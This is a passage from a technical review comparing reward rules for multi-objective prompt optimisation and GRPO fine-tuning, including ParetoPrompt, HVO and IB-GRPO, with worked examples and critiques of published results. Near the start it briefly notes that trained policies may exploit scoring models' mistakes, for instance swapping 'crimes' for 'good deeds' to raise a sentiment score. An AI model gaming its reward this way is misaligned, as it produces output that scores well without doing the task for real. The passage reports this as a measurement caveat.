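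The same models provided the rewards and scored the results, so a policy could gain by exploiting their mistakes. Some published examples suggest that they did make mistakes. The frozen model changed "Take your penalty." to "Take thy penalty.", which scored 83.3 for positive sentiment. It made another sentence more positive by replacing "crimes" with "good deeds". Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that such changes lower the content score and advise caution with the sentiment scores. Human ratings would help, since a high style score doesn't guarantee good English. For example, "Yes, my lord." became "And shall be, my lord.", which scored 97.5 for style.

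The table gives no spread across the three seeds, so we can't easily tell which differences are real. A similar experiment by Zhao, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Prompt Optimization*, suggests that the spread can be large. When they trained a prompt writer on the sum of three rewards, its hypervolume averaged 572 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 135, or 24%. Their measure is probably noisier than a mean over many outputs. Still, I wouldn't draw conclusions from the gaps of 0.5 to 5% between most of the rules. Only the product rule's 17% lead in style transfer looks large enough to take seriously.

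The results also include no row for the frozen models without a prompt or with a hand-written one. On translation, BLEU varies by only 1.5 points between the rules, perhaps because five extra tokens don't affect flan-T5-small much. If so, the translation task couldn't distinguish between the rules.

### Later experiments

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the four-way comparison on the same models or larger ones. Lu and Jiang tested nine rules on models with up to 8 billion parameters, including the weighted sum and MGDA but not the product or hypervolume. They also tuned the models directly instead of training a separate prompt writer.

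Zhao and colleagues come closest. They compared a sum, a product and a form of hypervolume as rewards for a policy much like RLPrompt's. In four classification tasks, the goals were accuracy and a grammatical prompt. In the fifth task, GPT-2 XL rewrote negative restaurant reviews as positive ones, with rewards for content, sentiment and a grammatical prompt. The table gives the hypervolume of 64 prompts from each trained policy:

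| Task | Sum | Product | Hypervolume increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 76.5 | 63.3 | 77.2 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 32.0 | 27.4 | 36.2 |
| Yahoo topics | 39.8 | 27.5 | 42.2 |
| Yelp ratings | 35.5 | 27.0 | 40.4 |
| Rewriting reviews | 572 | 725 | 1,429 |

This nearly reverses the earlier ranking. The product rule comes last on all four classification tasks, and hypervolume wins everywhere.

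Part of the reason is that this version of hypervolume avoids the outlier problem. The program records the best trade-offs found so far and rewards each new prompt by how much it enlarges their hypervolume. For the rewriting task, Zhao and colleagues first average each score over 128 outputs, so each prompt is a single point and one lucky output barely moves it.

Hypervolume also has an advantage now, because it is the final measure as well as a training reward. It favours a varied set of prompts, which the product rule doesn't produce. On the rewriting task, the highest scores that any of the product rule's prompts reached were 17.2 for sentiment, 44.7 for content and 0.95 for grammar. Multiplying these gives a maximum possible hypervolume of about 730, and the actual figure is 725. The comparison is approximate because the scores are averages over three runs, but one prompt must have come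 close to all three maxima at once, and the other 63 added almost nothing to the hypervolume. This hardly matters to a developer who needs only one prompt, but it is a serious weakness for one who wants a choice of trade-offs.

In circuit design, the developer does want a choice. In *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes code for circuits and receives its earlier designs as input. The model explored the trade-offs better when the reward was based on each new circuit's hypervolume contribution than when it was a single combined score, which tended to make the model repeat the same circuits. The evidence comes from only one benchmark.

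Other recent methods search for a set of prompts without training a policy. *MO-CAPO* (2026) searches over instructions and worked examples while keeping track of cost. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) starts with a fixed list of candidate prompts (100 in its main summarisation experiments) and chooses which to test next so that it can find the Pareto-optimal ones within a limited budget. Its two objectives are brevity and overlap with a reference summary. Neither method has to combine the objectives into one training reward, because the user can pick a trade-off from the finished set.

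## ParetoPrompt: learning from which prompt dominates which

Zhao and colleagues tested the sum, the product and the hypervolume increment against their own method, ParetoPrompt. It draws two prompts for the same input, checks whether the scores of one dominate those of the other, and trains the policy on the result, without ever combining the rewards. The policy is the same kind of small network as RLPrompt's and writes five-token prompts.

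### A loss for each kind of pair

The program keeps an older copy of the policy, π<sub>ref</sub>, for comparison. For prompts *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, *h* measures how far the current policy has shifted towards *z*<sub>1</sub> since that copy:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_1\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(z_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_2\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(z_2\mid x)}$$

If *z*<sub>1</sub> dominates *z*<sub>2</sub>, the loss is one of these two:

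$$\ell_{DPO}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad \ell_{IPO}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps pushing the two prompts apart without limit. The IPO loss (identity preference optimisation) stops at a fixed gap, which makes overfitting less likely. If neither prompt dominates, the loss is

$$\ell_{nd}=\lambda\max(|h|-\epsilon,\,0)$$

In the classification experiments, β and τ are 0.5, λ is 1 and ε is 0.1.

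Suppose the old copy gave both prompts a probability of one in a million, and the current policy gives them 1.2 and 0.9 in a million. Then *h* = ln 1.2 − ln 0.9 = 0.288.

- **One dominates.** The outputs score (0.7, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4). The IPO loss is (0.288 − 1)² = 0.51, and it reaches zero at *h* = 1, when the better prompt is *e* ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other. The DPO loss is 0.62.
- **Neither dominates.** The outputs score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). The loss is 0.288 − 0.1 = 0.19, and training moves the probabilities back towards each other until their ratio is below *e*<sup>0.1</sup> ≈ 1.11.

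Zhao and colleagues want the policy to give undecided prompts similar probabilities, but the loss compares the policy with the old copy. If the copy made one prompt ten times as likely as the other, the loss preserves that ratio. This slows the decline in variety but can't restore variety that has gone. The program also replaces the old copy at intervals (200 steps worked better than 20 or 500), and each replacement lets the policy drift a little further.

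Even so, this loss matters, because when Zhao and colleagues trained on dominating pairs alone, the prompts clustered in one part of the front. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar failure in a toy problem, where a policy trained with DPO only on pairs without conflict missed large parts of the front.

### One prompt or a set of prompts

ParetoPrompt searches for a set of prompts spread along the Pareto front for the user to choose from, whereas MORL-Prompt's product rule is used to search for one balanced prompt. Having a set helps when users want different things, or when a user can't name a trade-off before seeing some examples. But someone has to test the prompts to find out which trade-off each one makes, and some will be useless, such as one that makes the model copy its input.

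Hypervolume is better suited to scoring a set of prompts than a single prompt. A single prompt has no spread of trade-offs to reward, and the choice of reference point largely determines which trade-off scores highest.

For example, suppose the best attainable scores for content and style lie on the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With the reference point at (0, 0), a prompt with content score *c* has a hypervolume of *c*(1 − *c*), so the best single prompt is (0.5, 0.5). With the reference point at (−1, 0), the hypervolume is (*c* + 1)(1 − *c*), and the best prompt is (0, 1), which keeps no content. Moving the reference point hardly affects the best set of nine prompts, whose content scores change from 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 to 0, 0.11, …, 0.89.

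The even spacing depends on the front being straight. On a curved front, the best set is denser where the front is steeper, according to *Uncrowded Hypervolume-based Multi-objective Optimization with Gene-pool Optimal Mixing* (2020). Hypervolume therefore still favours some trade-offs over others.

Dominance has no such preference, and it can also keep the balanced prompts that weighted sums miss.

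### Results on rewriting

For the task of rewriting negative reviews as positive ones, Zhao and colleagues tested two more baselines besides the three reward rules:

- **Sum in pairs** uses the IPO loss but prefers whichever prompt has the higher sum.
- **InstOptima** trains no policy. It starts with 16 hand-written prompts, has Llama 2 7B vary and combine them, and selects the survivors mainly by dominance.

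| Method | Hypervolume | Undominated prompts | Highest sentiment | Highest content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 572 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 46.7 |
| Product | 725 | 6.6 | 17.2 | 44.7 |
| Hypervolume increment | 1,429 | 13.2 | 33.4 | 52.6 |
| Sum in pairs | 1,166 | 26.8 | 19.6 | 68.0 |
| InstOptima | 1,838 | 11.6 | 30.5 | 77.5 |
| ParetoPrompt, DPO | 2,007 | 34.0 | 30.7 | 69.9 |
| ParetoPrompt, IPO | 2,406 | 34.8 | 36.5 | 82.9 |

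Part of the gain comes from comparing prompts in pairs, which doubles the hypervolume even when the sum of the rewards determines which prompt wins. Using dominance instead and adding the loss for undecided pairs together double it again.

InstOptima came closest, with 76% of the best hypervolume. The DPO version's lead over it is smaller than the standard deviation of either method over three runs. InstOptima also relies on dominance, so this result is better evidence for using dominance than for training a policy. Llama 2 was also a weak prompt writer by current standards, and a newer model might close the gap.

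Even the best of these prompts scores only 36.5 out of 100 on sentiment, so whichever one a user picks will mostly fail to make the review positive.

### Results on classification

For the four classification tasks, where the frozen model is RoBERTa-large, Zhao and colleagues trained each method twice. The first time, they scored prompts with a grammar classifier in both training and testing. The second time, they used perplexity in training and the grammar classifier in testing. The table gives the hypervolume.

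| Task | Increment | InstOptima | ParetoPrompt, IPO | Increment (perplexity) | InstOptima (perplexity) | ParetoPrompt, IPO (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 77.2 | 70.6 | 83.0 | 55.3 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 36.2 | 31.0 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 32.6 | 34.0 |
| Yahoo topics | 42.2 | 40.7 | 48.2 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 35.5 |
| Yelp ratings | 40.4 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 20.5 | 35.1 | 39.8 |

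With matching scores, the hypervolume increment is the closest baseline, and it beats ParetoPrompt on five-class film reviews. ParetoPrompt has a clear lead only on Yahoo topics. According to the abstract, ParetoPrompt "consistently outperforms" methods that use the actual scores, but Zhao and colleagues claim only "comparable performance" in their conference slides, which describes the classification results better.

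ParetoPrompt has a larger advantage when the training score is slightly wrong. After the switch to perplexity, it lost 7 points on average, while the hypervolume increment lost 17. Dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching a scale doesn't change it, which is how Zhao and colleagues explain the difference. But perplexity also orders some prompts differently from the grammar score. On 1,000 random prompts, the rank correlation between the two was −0.47, and it would be −1 if they always ranked the same prompt as better. They probably rank about a third of pairs differently, which would explain why ParetoPrompt still lost 13 to 15 points on two of the tasks.

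### Does the evaluation favour ParetoPrompt?

The hypervolume of a whole set of prompts rewards variety, and ParetoPrompt is the only trained policy with a loss meant to preserve variety. For a user who needs a single prompt, a fairer test would compare the best prompt from each method under a few fixed trade-offs. The comparison with the hypervolume increment is stronger evidence for ParetoPrompt, because that method was trained on a form of the final measure and still scored lower than ParetoPrompt on rewriting.

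InstOptima may have been at a disadvantage too. The other methods drew 64 prompts from a trained policy, but InstOptima has no policy and began with a population of 16 prompts. If Zhao and colleagues scored only 16 of its prompts, the comparison is uneven.

They also measured the average distance from the best-known front to each method's nearest prompt. ParetoPrompt had the shortest distance, at 14.4 for the IPO version, compared with 17.1 for InstOptima. The true front is unknown, so they built the best-known front from the best prompts of all the methods combined. A method that supplied many of those prompts therefore automatically has a shorter distance.

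### What dominance leaves out

A pair in which one prompt dominates the other counts the same whether the content and style scores are (0.51, 0.51) and (0.50, 0.50) or (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1). Noise can easily determine which prompt dominates in the closer pair. The pair (0.90, 0.50) and (0.10, 0.51) counts as undecided, although almost any user would give up 0.01 of style for 0.80 of content.

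Undecided pairs also become more common as objectives are added. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, work out how common. If two random vectors have *m* independent scores and no ties, each score favours either vector with probability 1/2. One vector dominates only if all *m* scores favour the same one, so

$$P(\text{neither dominates}) = 1-2\cdot\Big(\frac12\Big)^m = 1-2^{1-m}$$

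If the objectives are independent, the chance that neither prompt in a pair dominates the other is 50% for two objectives, 75% for three, 87.5% for four and 99.8% for ten. ParetoPrompt compares eight pairs per step in the classification tasks. All eight are undecided in 0.4% of steps with two objectives and in 34% with four, and in those steps the policy learns nothing about which prompts are better. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest looser definitions of dominance. They also saw undecided pairs become more common as training went on.

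The Pareto front also becomes less useful for narrowing down choices when there are many objectives. In one family of test problems, Allmendinger and colleagues found that under 5% of solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99% with 20.

In practice, the method showed no visible problems with four objectives. When Zhao and colleagues added short outputs as a fourth goal in the rewriting task, the IPO version reached a hypervolume of 30,861, compared with 6,793 for the product and 6,279 for the sum. Its relative lead was larger than with three objectives, but this test left out the two strongest baselines.

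Real scores are seldom independent, and positive correlation makes dominance more common. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) used dominance with 60 objectives, each a test that a short program could pass or fail. With 60 independent scores, dominance would practically never occur. But in every run, the paper's method, POLPO, reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples. GRPO never reached that level in 512,000 samples when it was rewarded only for complete success, and reached it in 7 of 15 runs when the reward was the share of tests passed.

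### Other ways to learn from dominance

POLPO tunes the model itself and handles undecided pairs differently from ParetoPrompt. Suppose three programs have test results of (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The first dominates the third because it passes the same test and one more, but the other two pairs are undecided. POLPO raises the probability of ranking the first above the third and lets the second take any place in the ranking, so the undecided pairs add no loss.

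*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) instead sorts answers into ranks for GRPO. Undominated answers come first, then those dominated only by answers in the first rank, and so on. In the example, this puts (0, 0, 1) above (1, 0, 0), although neither dominates the other.

A pairwise loss can do worse than a single reward. Yamashita and colleagues also tried DPO on every pair in which one member dominates the other, which is close to ParetoPrompt without its loss for undecided pairs. On short Python problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 39.7% when trained this way, 42.5% when trained by GRPO with the share of tests passed as the reward, and 44.7% when trained with POLPO. On instructions with several constraints, this DPO method beat GRPO by about four points.

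Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested dominance more directly in *GPDPO*. They added a pairwise loss to ordinary reinforcement learning for a model that calls software tools. The model reached 65.0% accuracy when dominance decided the pairs and 61.8% when a combined score did. A similar method without the pairwise loss reached 62.5%. Each figure comes from one run on a test of 597 questions, and the dominance version answered about 15 more questions correctly than the method without the pairwise loss and about 19 more than the combined-score version.

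### Choosing from a list of prompts

ParetoPrompt's rewriting experiment needed about 10 million outputs from the frozen model per run. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* uses at most 1,000 in its main tests, because it trains no policy and only chooses among existing prompts. Bandit problems are named after slot machines, whose payouts a player can learn only by playing. Here each prompt is a machine, and testing it on one document returns a vector of scores.

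The simplest approach tests every prompt equally often. The paper's method for finding the Pareto front, GENPSI, works in rounds:

1. It tests the remaining prompts and estimates their average scores.
2. It calculates how clearly each prompt lies on or off the front. For a prompt at (0.5, 0.4) with a competitor at (0.7, 0.5), the margin is 0.1, the smaller of the two differences.
3. It settles the clearest cases and spends the remaining tests on the others.

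Unlike ParetoPrompt, this method uses the size of each difference. One version also trains a small neural network to predict scores from a numerical description of the prompt, so testing one prompt provides information about similar ones.

With 100 prompts and eight to ten tests per prompt, GENPSI recovered about 90% of the hypervolume of the list's true front, while equal testing recovered 80 to 85%. With 30 or 50 prompts, the difference was smaller, and equal testing sometimes did better.

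A companion method, GENSEC, returns a single prompt. The user sets a minimum for one score, such as brevity, and GENSEC looks for the prompt with the best other score among those that meet the minimum. Setting a minimum is often easier than choosing weights. In two of the four main settings, GENSEC achieved over 80% and over 90% of the best possible score, while testing all prompts equally achieved 20 to 50%. But on news summaries by Gemma-7B with 100 candidates, it usually failed to find an acceptable prompt, though it did well with 30 or 50.

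Neither method can find a prompt that isn't on the list, so the 90% doesn't measure how good the list is. A developer could use ParetoPrompt to write the candidates and GENPSI to identify which are worth offering to the user.

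## HVO and IB-GRPO: indicator rewards within a group of answers

ParetoPrompt compares prompts two at a time. GRPO samples a group of answers and needs one number for each, which two recent methods calculate from the group. HVO (hypervolume optimisation) takes the distance between each of an answer's scores and the worst such score in the group, then multiplies these distances. IB-GRPO (indicator-based GRPO) compares every pair of answers with the epsilon indicator. The two methods can rank the same answers in opposite orders.

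HVO and IB-GRPO both tune a 7-billion-parameter language model, so their results are evidence about the reward rules, not about small steering policies. GRPO could train a steering policy with either rule unchanged.

### HVO: a product measured from the group's worst scores

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, train Qwen2.5-7B to summarise news articles and US bills. UniEval, an automatic evaluator, scores each summary on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The model writes eight summaries of each text, and summary *i* gets the reward

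$$R_i=\prod_k \min\big(0.99,\; r_{i,k}-\min_j r_{j,k}+0.1\big)$$

For each objective *k*, the program finds the worst score in the group, measures how far summary *i* is above it and adds 0.1 so that no factor is zero. It then multiplies the factors. The cap of 0.99 rarely matters.

Suppose a group has three answers and two objectives. The worst score on each objective is 0.5, so HVO measures from the point (0.4, 0.4):

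| Answer | Sum | HVO reward | Hypervolume contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | 1.4 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.02 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.04 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 1.4 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.02 |

All three answers tie under the plain sum, so the group gives GRPO no learning signal. HVO gives the balanced answer an advantage of +1.41 and the other two −0.71 each.

HVO's reward is the volume of one answer's box, so it is a product reward with a moving reference point. Despite its name, HVO never computes the hypervolume of a set. The last column shows the contributions that a set-based reward would use. Here the two rules give the same advantages, but they differ when a group contains duplicates, which contribute nothing under the set-based rule.

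Song and colleagues justify the rule partly by the fact that hypervolume agrees with dominance. That is an advantage when comparing sets, but for single answers a weighted sum with positive weights agrees with dominance too, so this is no reason to prefer HVO to the sum.

### What the moving reference point does

Since HVO subtracts the group's worst score on each objective, it ignores how good the group is overall on that objective. Suppose two summaries score (0.95, 0.30) and (0.90, 0.35) on fluency and consistency. Multiplying the raw scores favours the second, 0.315 to 0.285, because consistency is the weak point. HVO gives both 0.015. It favours answers that stay clear of the bottom of their group on every objective, but doesn't put extra weight on the objective that most needs work.

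One bad answer can also change how the others rank. Adding a fourth answer with scores of (0.6, 0.1) to the group of three moves the reference point to (0.4, 0). The rewards of the original three become 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09, so (0.9, 0.5) now ranks above the balanced answer. All three are now far above the reference point on the second objective, so the first objective counts for more.

### HVO's results on summaries

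The table compares the untrained model with GRPO on a plain sum and with HVO. BillSum contains the bills and CNN/DailyMail the news articles.

| Dataset and method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BillSum** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.948 | 0.892 |
| GRPO, sum | 0.959 | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| HVO | 0.964 | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.928 |
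| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | | |
| Untrained | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| GRPO, sum | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.922 |
| HVO | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.943 |

HVO raised every score on both datasets, which is the best evidence for it. Training on the sum raised the average but lowered consistency on BillSum and fluency on CNN/DailyMail, a mild form of objective collapse. HVO scored lower than the sum on relevance for CNN/DailyMail, at 0.934 against 0.954.

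It is odd that HVO also has the higher average, since the sum optimises the average directly. The sum-trained model probably hadn't reached its best, or the two runs differed in some other way. Song and colleagues point out that the answers' scores stayed more varied for longer under HVO. They say this strengthens the advantage signal, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a wider spread doesn't make the advantages larger. More variety could still help the model find better summaries.

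A length reward may be the other difference. When UniEval was the only source of reward, the summaries became very short, as they did in Lu and Jiang's experiment. Song and colleagues therefore added

$$R_{\text{length}}=\frac{1}{1+(x/16)^2}$$

where *x* is the gap between a summary's compression ratio (the length of the source divided by the length of the summary) and the average ratio of human summaries. If the human average is 15, a ten-word summary of a 900-word article gets 0.04, but a copy of the whole article still gets 0.57. The formula therefore mainly prevents summaries that are too short. Song and colleagues list its settings only under HVO. If the plain-sum run didn't have this reward, the comparison mixes two changes.

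UniEval provided both the training reward and the test scores, so part of the gain could come from exploiting its mistakes. This also weakens the comparison with GPT-4-turbo, which averaged 0.904 and 0.921 without training on UniEval. The results don't include human ratings or the spread over repeated runs.

Song and colleagues also report an "HV score", on which HVO beats the sum by 44% on BillSum, although HVO's average score is less than 2% higher. The numbers in the table match HVO's own product, with the worst scores taken across all the models compared, so the HV score isn't the hypervolume of a set either. Adding a weaker model to the table would change every other model's HV score.

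### IB-GRPO: how hard an answer is to match

In IB-GRPO, Wang and colleagues score each answer by how hard it is for the others in its group to match. Each other answer lowers its fitness by *e*<sup>−lead/κ</sup>, where the lead is the scored answer's largest margin over that other answer on any one objective. Wang and colleagues set κ to 0.05, so each extra 0.05 of lead divides the penalty by about 2.7.

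For the same three answers as before:

- (0.9, 0.5) leads the balanced answer by 0.2 and the opposite one by 0.4, so its fitness is −(*e*<sup>−4</sup> + *e*<sup>−8</sup>) = −0.019.
- (0.7, 0.7) leads each of the others by only 0.2, so its fitness is −2*e*<sup>−4</sup> = −0.037.
- (0.5, 0.9) mirrors the first answer and also gets −0.019.

The balanced answer ranks last for any κ, and GRPO turns these small differences into advantages of +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. HVO gives advantages of −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71.

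The picture changes when the group includes an answer that another one dominates. This table adds (0.6, 0.6), which the balanced answer dominates, and gives the GRPO advantages under each rule:

| Answer | Sum | HVO | Hypervolume contribution | IB-GRPO, κ = 0.05 | IB-GRPO, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | +0.58 | −0.39 | +0.23 | +0.59 | +0.88 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | +0.58 | +1.69 | +1.15 | +0.55 | −0.22 |
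| (0.5, 0.9) | +0.58 | −0.39 | +0.23 | +0.59 | +0.88 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | −1.73 | −0.91 | −1.61 | −1.73 | −1.54 |

At κ = 0.05, the dominated answer gets a penalty of *e*<sup>2</sup> = 7.4 from the balanced answer alone. This is so much larger than the other penalties that the remaining three answers get almost equal scores. IB-GRPO then mostly discourages dominated answers and hardly distinguishes among the rest. With a larger κ, the penalties are more similar, and the preference for lopsided answers returns.

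Zitzler and Künzli designed this fitness for evolutionary programs that use only the order of the solutions. GRPO also uses the size of the differences in fitness, so κ influences training more than its role in the original method suggests.

### IB-GRPO's results on learning paths

The task is to recommend a sequence of 5, 10 or 20 concepts for a student to practise. There are four rewards:

- **Learning effect:** the student's improvement between a test before the sequence and one after it, as a share of the largest possible improvement.
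- **Difficulty:** how close the concepts are to the level at which similar students learned most.
- **Length:** 1 if the sequence is within one item of the requested length. Otherwise the reward is negative and falls by 0.1 per extra item.
- **Diversity:** how little the sequence overlaps with the others in its group.

A neural network trained on real exercise records simulates the students. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B learns to imitate sequences found by a genetic algorithm and older reinforcement-learning systems. GRPO then samples eight sequences per student.

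With the epsilon indicator, the length reward can almost eliminate a sequence's penalty for being worse at teaching than another. The reward drops from 1 to −0.1 when the length error grows from one item to two, so a sequence within one item of the target length scores at least 1.1 higher on length than one that misses by more. The first sequence's penalty from this comparison is at most *e*<sup>−22</sup>, however much better the second is at teaching.

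IB-GRPO had the highest learning effect in every setting:

| Dataset and length | IB-GRPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Junyi, 20 concepts | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Junyi, 10 concepts | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Junyi, 5 concepts | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| ASSIST09, 20 concepts | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| ASSIST09, 10 concepts | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| ASSIST09, 5 concepts | 0.42 | 0.38 |

These results are weak evidence about the effect of the reward rule, because they cover only one of the four objectives and the other methods also lack IB-GRPO's language model, its initial supervised training, or both. On Junyi, the best competing methods for 20 and 10 concepts are two systems that prompt a language model, and Wang and colleagues copied their scores from the original papers instead of rerunning them.

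The ablations mostly test other parts of the system. Removing the difficulty reward lowered the learning effect for 20-concept sequences on both datasets but made little difference for 5-concept sequences on Junyi. For the supervised start, combining sequences from both sources balanced learning effect and diversity better than using either source alone. Random sequences were very diverse but had almost no learning effect.

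Only one comparison isolates the reward rule. Wang and colleagues trained the same model with IB-GRPO, HVO and *GDPO* (2026), which normalises each reward separately, and kept all other settings the same. HVO and GDPO often met the length requirement but did worse than IB-GRPO on difficulty and diversity. However, the results appear only in a radar chart whose axes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each dataset, which can make a tiny difference look large. The experiment also didn't include a plain sum of the rewards, so we can't tell whether any of the three rules improves on it.

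### Do volume rewards vanish when answers are alike?

Learning paths for the same student tend to be similar. Wang and colleagues argue that this similarity makes hypervolume contributions negligible, so volume-based rewards, including HVO's, give vanishing gradients. But HVO doesn't use these contributions, and GRPO rescales whatever reward differences remain.

If the differences between the three answers shrink to a tenth of their size, the scores become (0.72, 0.68), (0.70, 0.70) and (0.68, 0.72), and the HVO rewards become 0.0140, 0.0144 and 0.0140. After rescaling, the advantages are still −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71.

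The true contributions, measured from the same point as HVO's boxes, are 0.0020, 0.0004 and 0.0020. GRPO rescales these too, so the signal doesn't vanish, but it reverses, and the balanced answer now ranks last. Each lopsided answer adds a strip 0.02 wide and 0.1 long, where 0.1 is the offset, while the balanced answer adds a square with sides of 0.02. In this example, the balanced answer has the largest contribution only when neighbouring answers are more than 0.1 apart on each objective.

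The criticism holds for contributions when a group contains exact duplicates. If a group of eight consists of two copies each of four different answers, every contribution is zero and the model learns nothing from it. HVO and IB-GRPO can still give the four answers different rewards.

What HVO does lose in a group of similar answers is most of its difference from the plain sum. If *d<sub>k</sub>* is an answer's lead over the worst score on objective *k*, and these leads are much smaller than the offset δ, then with *M* objectives

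$$\prod_k(\delta+d_k)\approx\delta^M+\delta^{M-1}\sum_k d_k$$

The first term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor in front of the sum. The result is approximately the advantage the plain sum would give.

HVO stops favouring balance as training makes the answers more alike, unless the developer reduces the offset. For example, HVO gives the answers (0.9, 0.6), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.8) advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. When the differences between answers are a tenth as large, as in (0.63, 0.60), (0.61, 0.61) and (0.60, 0.62), the advantages become +1.41, −0.59 and −0.82. Adding the two scores instead gives +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71 in both cases.

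HVO's signal could also weaken because Wang and colleagues add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With four objectives and leads near zero, HVO's rewards are around 0.0001, and their standard deviation might be 0.00002. A constant of 0.0001 would then shrink the advantages to a sixth of their proper size. Multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 would fix this.

### Rewards based on a real set

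Some 2026 systems do use set-based hypervolume with GRPO. In *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, a circuit that passes its tests gets 1 point plus its hypervolume contribution, capped at 3, and one that fails gets 0. The objectives are power, delay and area, each measured as a ratio to a reference circuit so that higher is better.

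The contribution is measured against the model's earlier designs, which are in its prompt, not against the other answers in the GRPO group. Two identical answers in a group therefore don't reduce each other's contribution. When there are no earlier designs, the contribution is the product of the three ratios.

Suppose the first design scores (1, 1, 1). Repeating it would give a product of 1 again but a contribution of 0. A design that halves the power but needs 25% more area scores (2, 1, 0.8). Its product is 1.6, of which 0.8 overlaps with the first design, so its contribution is 0.8.

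The researchers compared the two rewards in the same training pipeline. The scores are shares of the hypervolume covered by the best circuits that all the methods found:

| Reward | 3B model, 1 circuit | 3B model, 10 circuits | 7B model, 1 circuit | 7B model, 10 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed plus product | 17.2% | 21.6% | 27.7% | 32.0% |
| Tests passed plus contribution | 22.9% | 32.4% | 26.7% | 43.2% |

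For the 7B model, training on the product worked slightly better for a single circuit, but training on the contribution worked far better for ten. The model trained on the product often repeated itself, and after ten circuits it scored below the original model's 38.4%. This is the clearest test of the product against the contribution, but it is small, with 78 training problems and 45 test problems. The researchers also chose training problems in which area and delay conflict, which suits a method that searches for trade-offs.

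*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* uses hypervolume less directly, in a first stage before it ranks answers by dominance. Like the method of Lu, Wang and colleagues, it multiplies a weighted sum (in this case of accuracy and efficient tool use) by a factor based on hypervolume gains. Here the factor depends on a running average, so one lucky answer has little effect, but GRPO still cancels the factor if all the answers in a group share it.

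Guevara, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning*, provide the theory that connects the box and the contribution. They want a model whose samples have the largest possible hypervolume, on average, when a user draws *n* of them. No fixed score for each answer can express this goal if *n* is more than 1, because an answer's value depends on what else the model tends to produce. For a small change to the model, the right reward for answer *x* is

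$$f_n(x)=n\,\mathbb E_A\big[H(A\cup\{x\})-H(A)\big]$$

where *A* is a set of *n* − 1 other samples from the current model. Training estimates this average from several such sets and recalculates it as the model changes.

If *n* = 1, then *A* is empty and the reward is the volume of the answer's own box. HVO's rule is therefore close to right for a user who sees a single answer, except that its reference point moves. For a user who will choose from ten answers, the reward should be the answer's contribution to the hypervolume of sets of ten.

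Guevara and colleagues tested the method on models that generate molecules, not on language models. On a task with two objectives, sets of ten molecules had an average hypervolume of 3.25, compared with 2.75 when the same training algorithm used the sum of the objectives. However, only 73% of the generated molecules were chemically valid, compared with 95% for the sum. The hypervolume figures count only the valid molecules.

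A group of answers can also share one reward. In *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), a language model writes several answers in a single output. The method draws random sets of weights for the objectives, finds the best answer's score under each set, and rewards the whole output with the average of those scores. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) had already given several policies a shared goal by training them to maximise their joint hypervolume.

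This shared reward uses weighted sums, so it can still fail to reward balanced answers. The set (0.9, 0.5), (0.7, 0.7), (0.5, 0.9) earns 0.8 on average over all weights, and removing the balanced answer, (0.7, 0.7), doesn't change that average. A hypervolume reward measured from (0.4, 0.4) would fall from 0.13 to 0.09 without it.

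## Improving the weighted sum: separate normalisation and changing weights

The weighted sums that performed worse than products and dominance in the earlier comparisons mostly used equal weights and left each reward on its original scale. Researchers have since improved the weighted sum in two ways, by giving the rewards the same spread before adding them and by changing the weights during training.

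### Spread acts as a hidden weight

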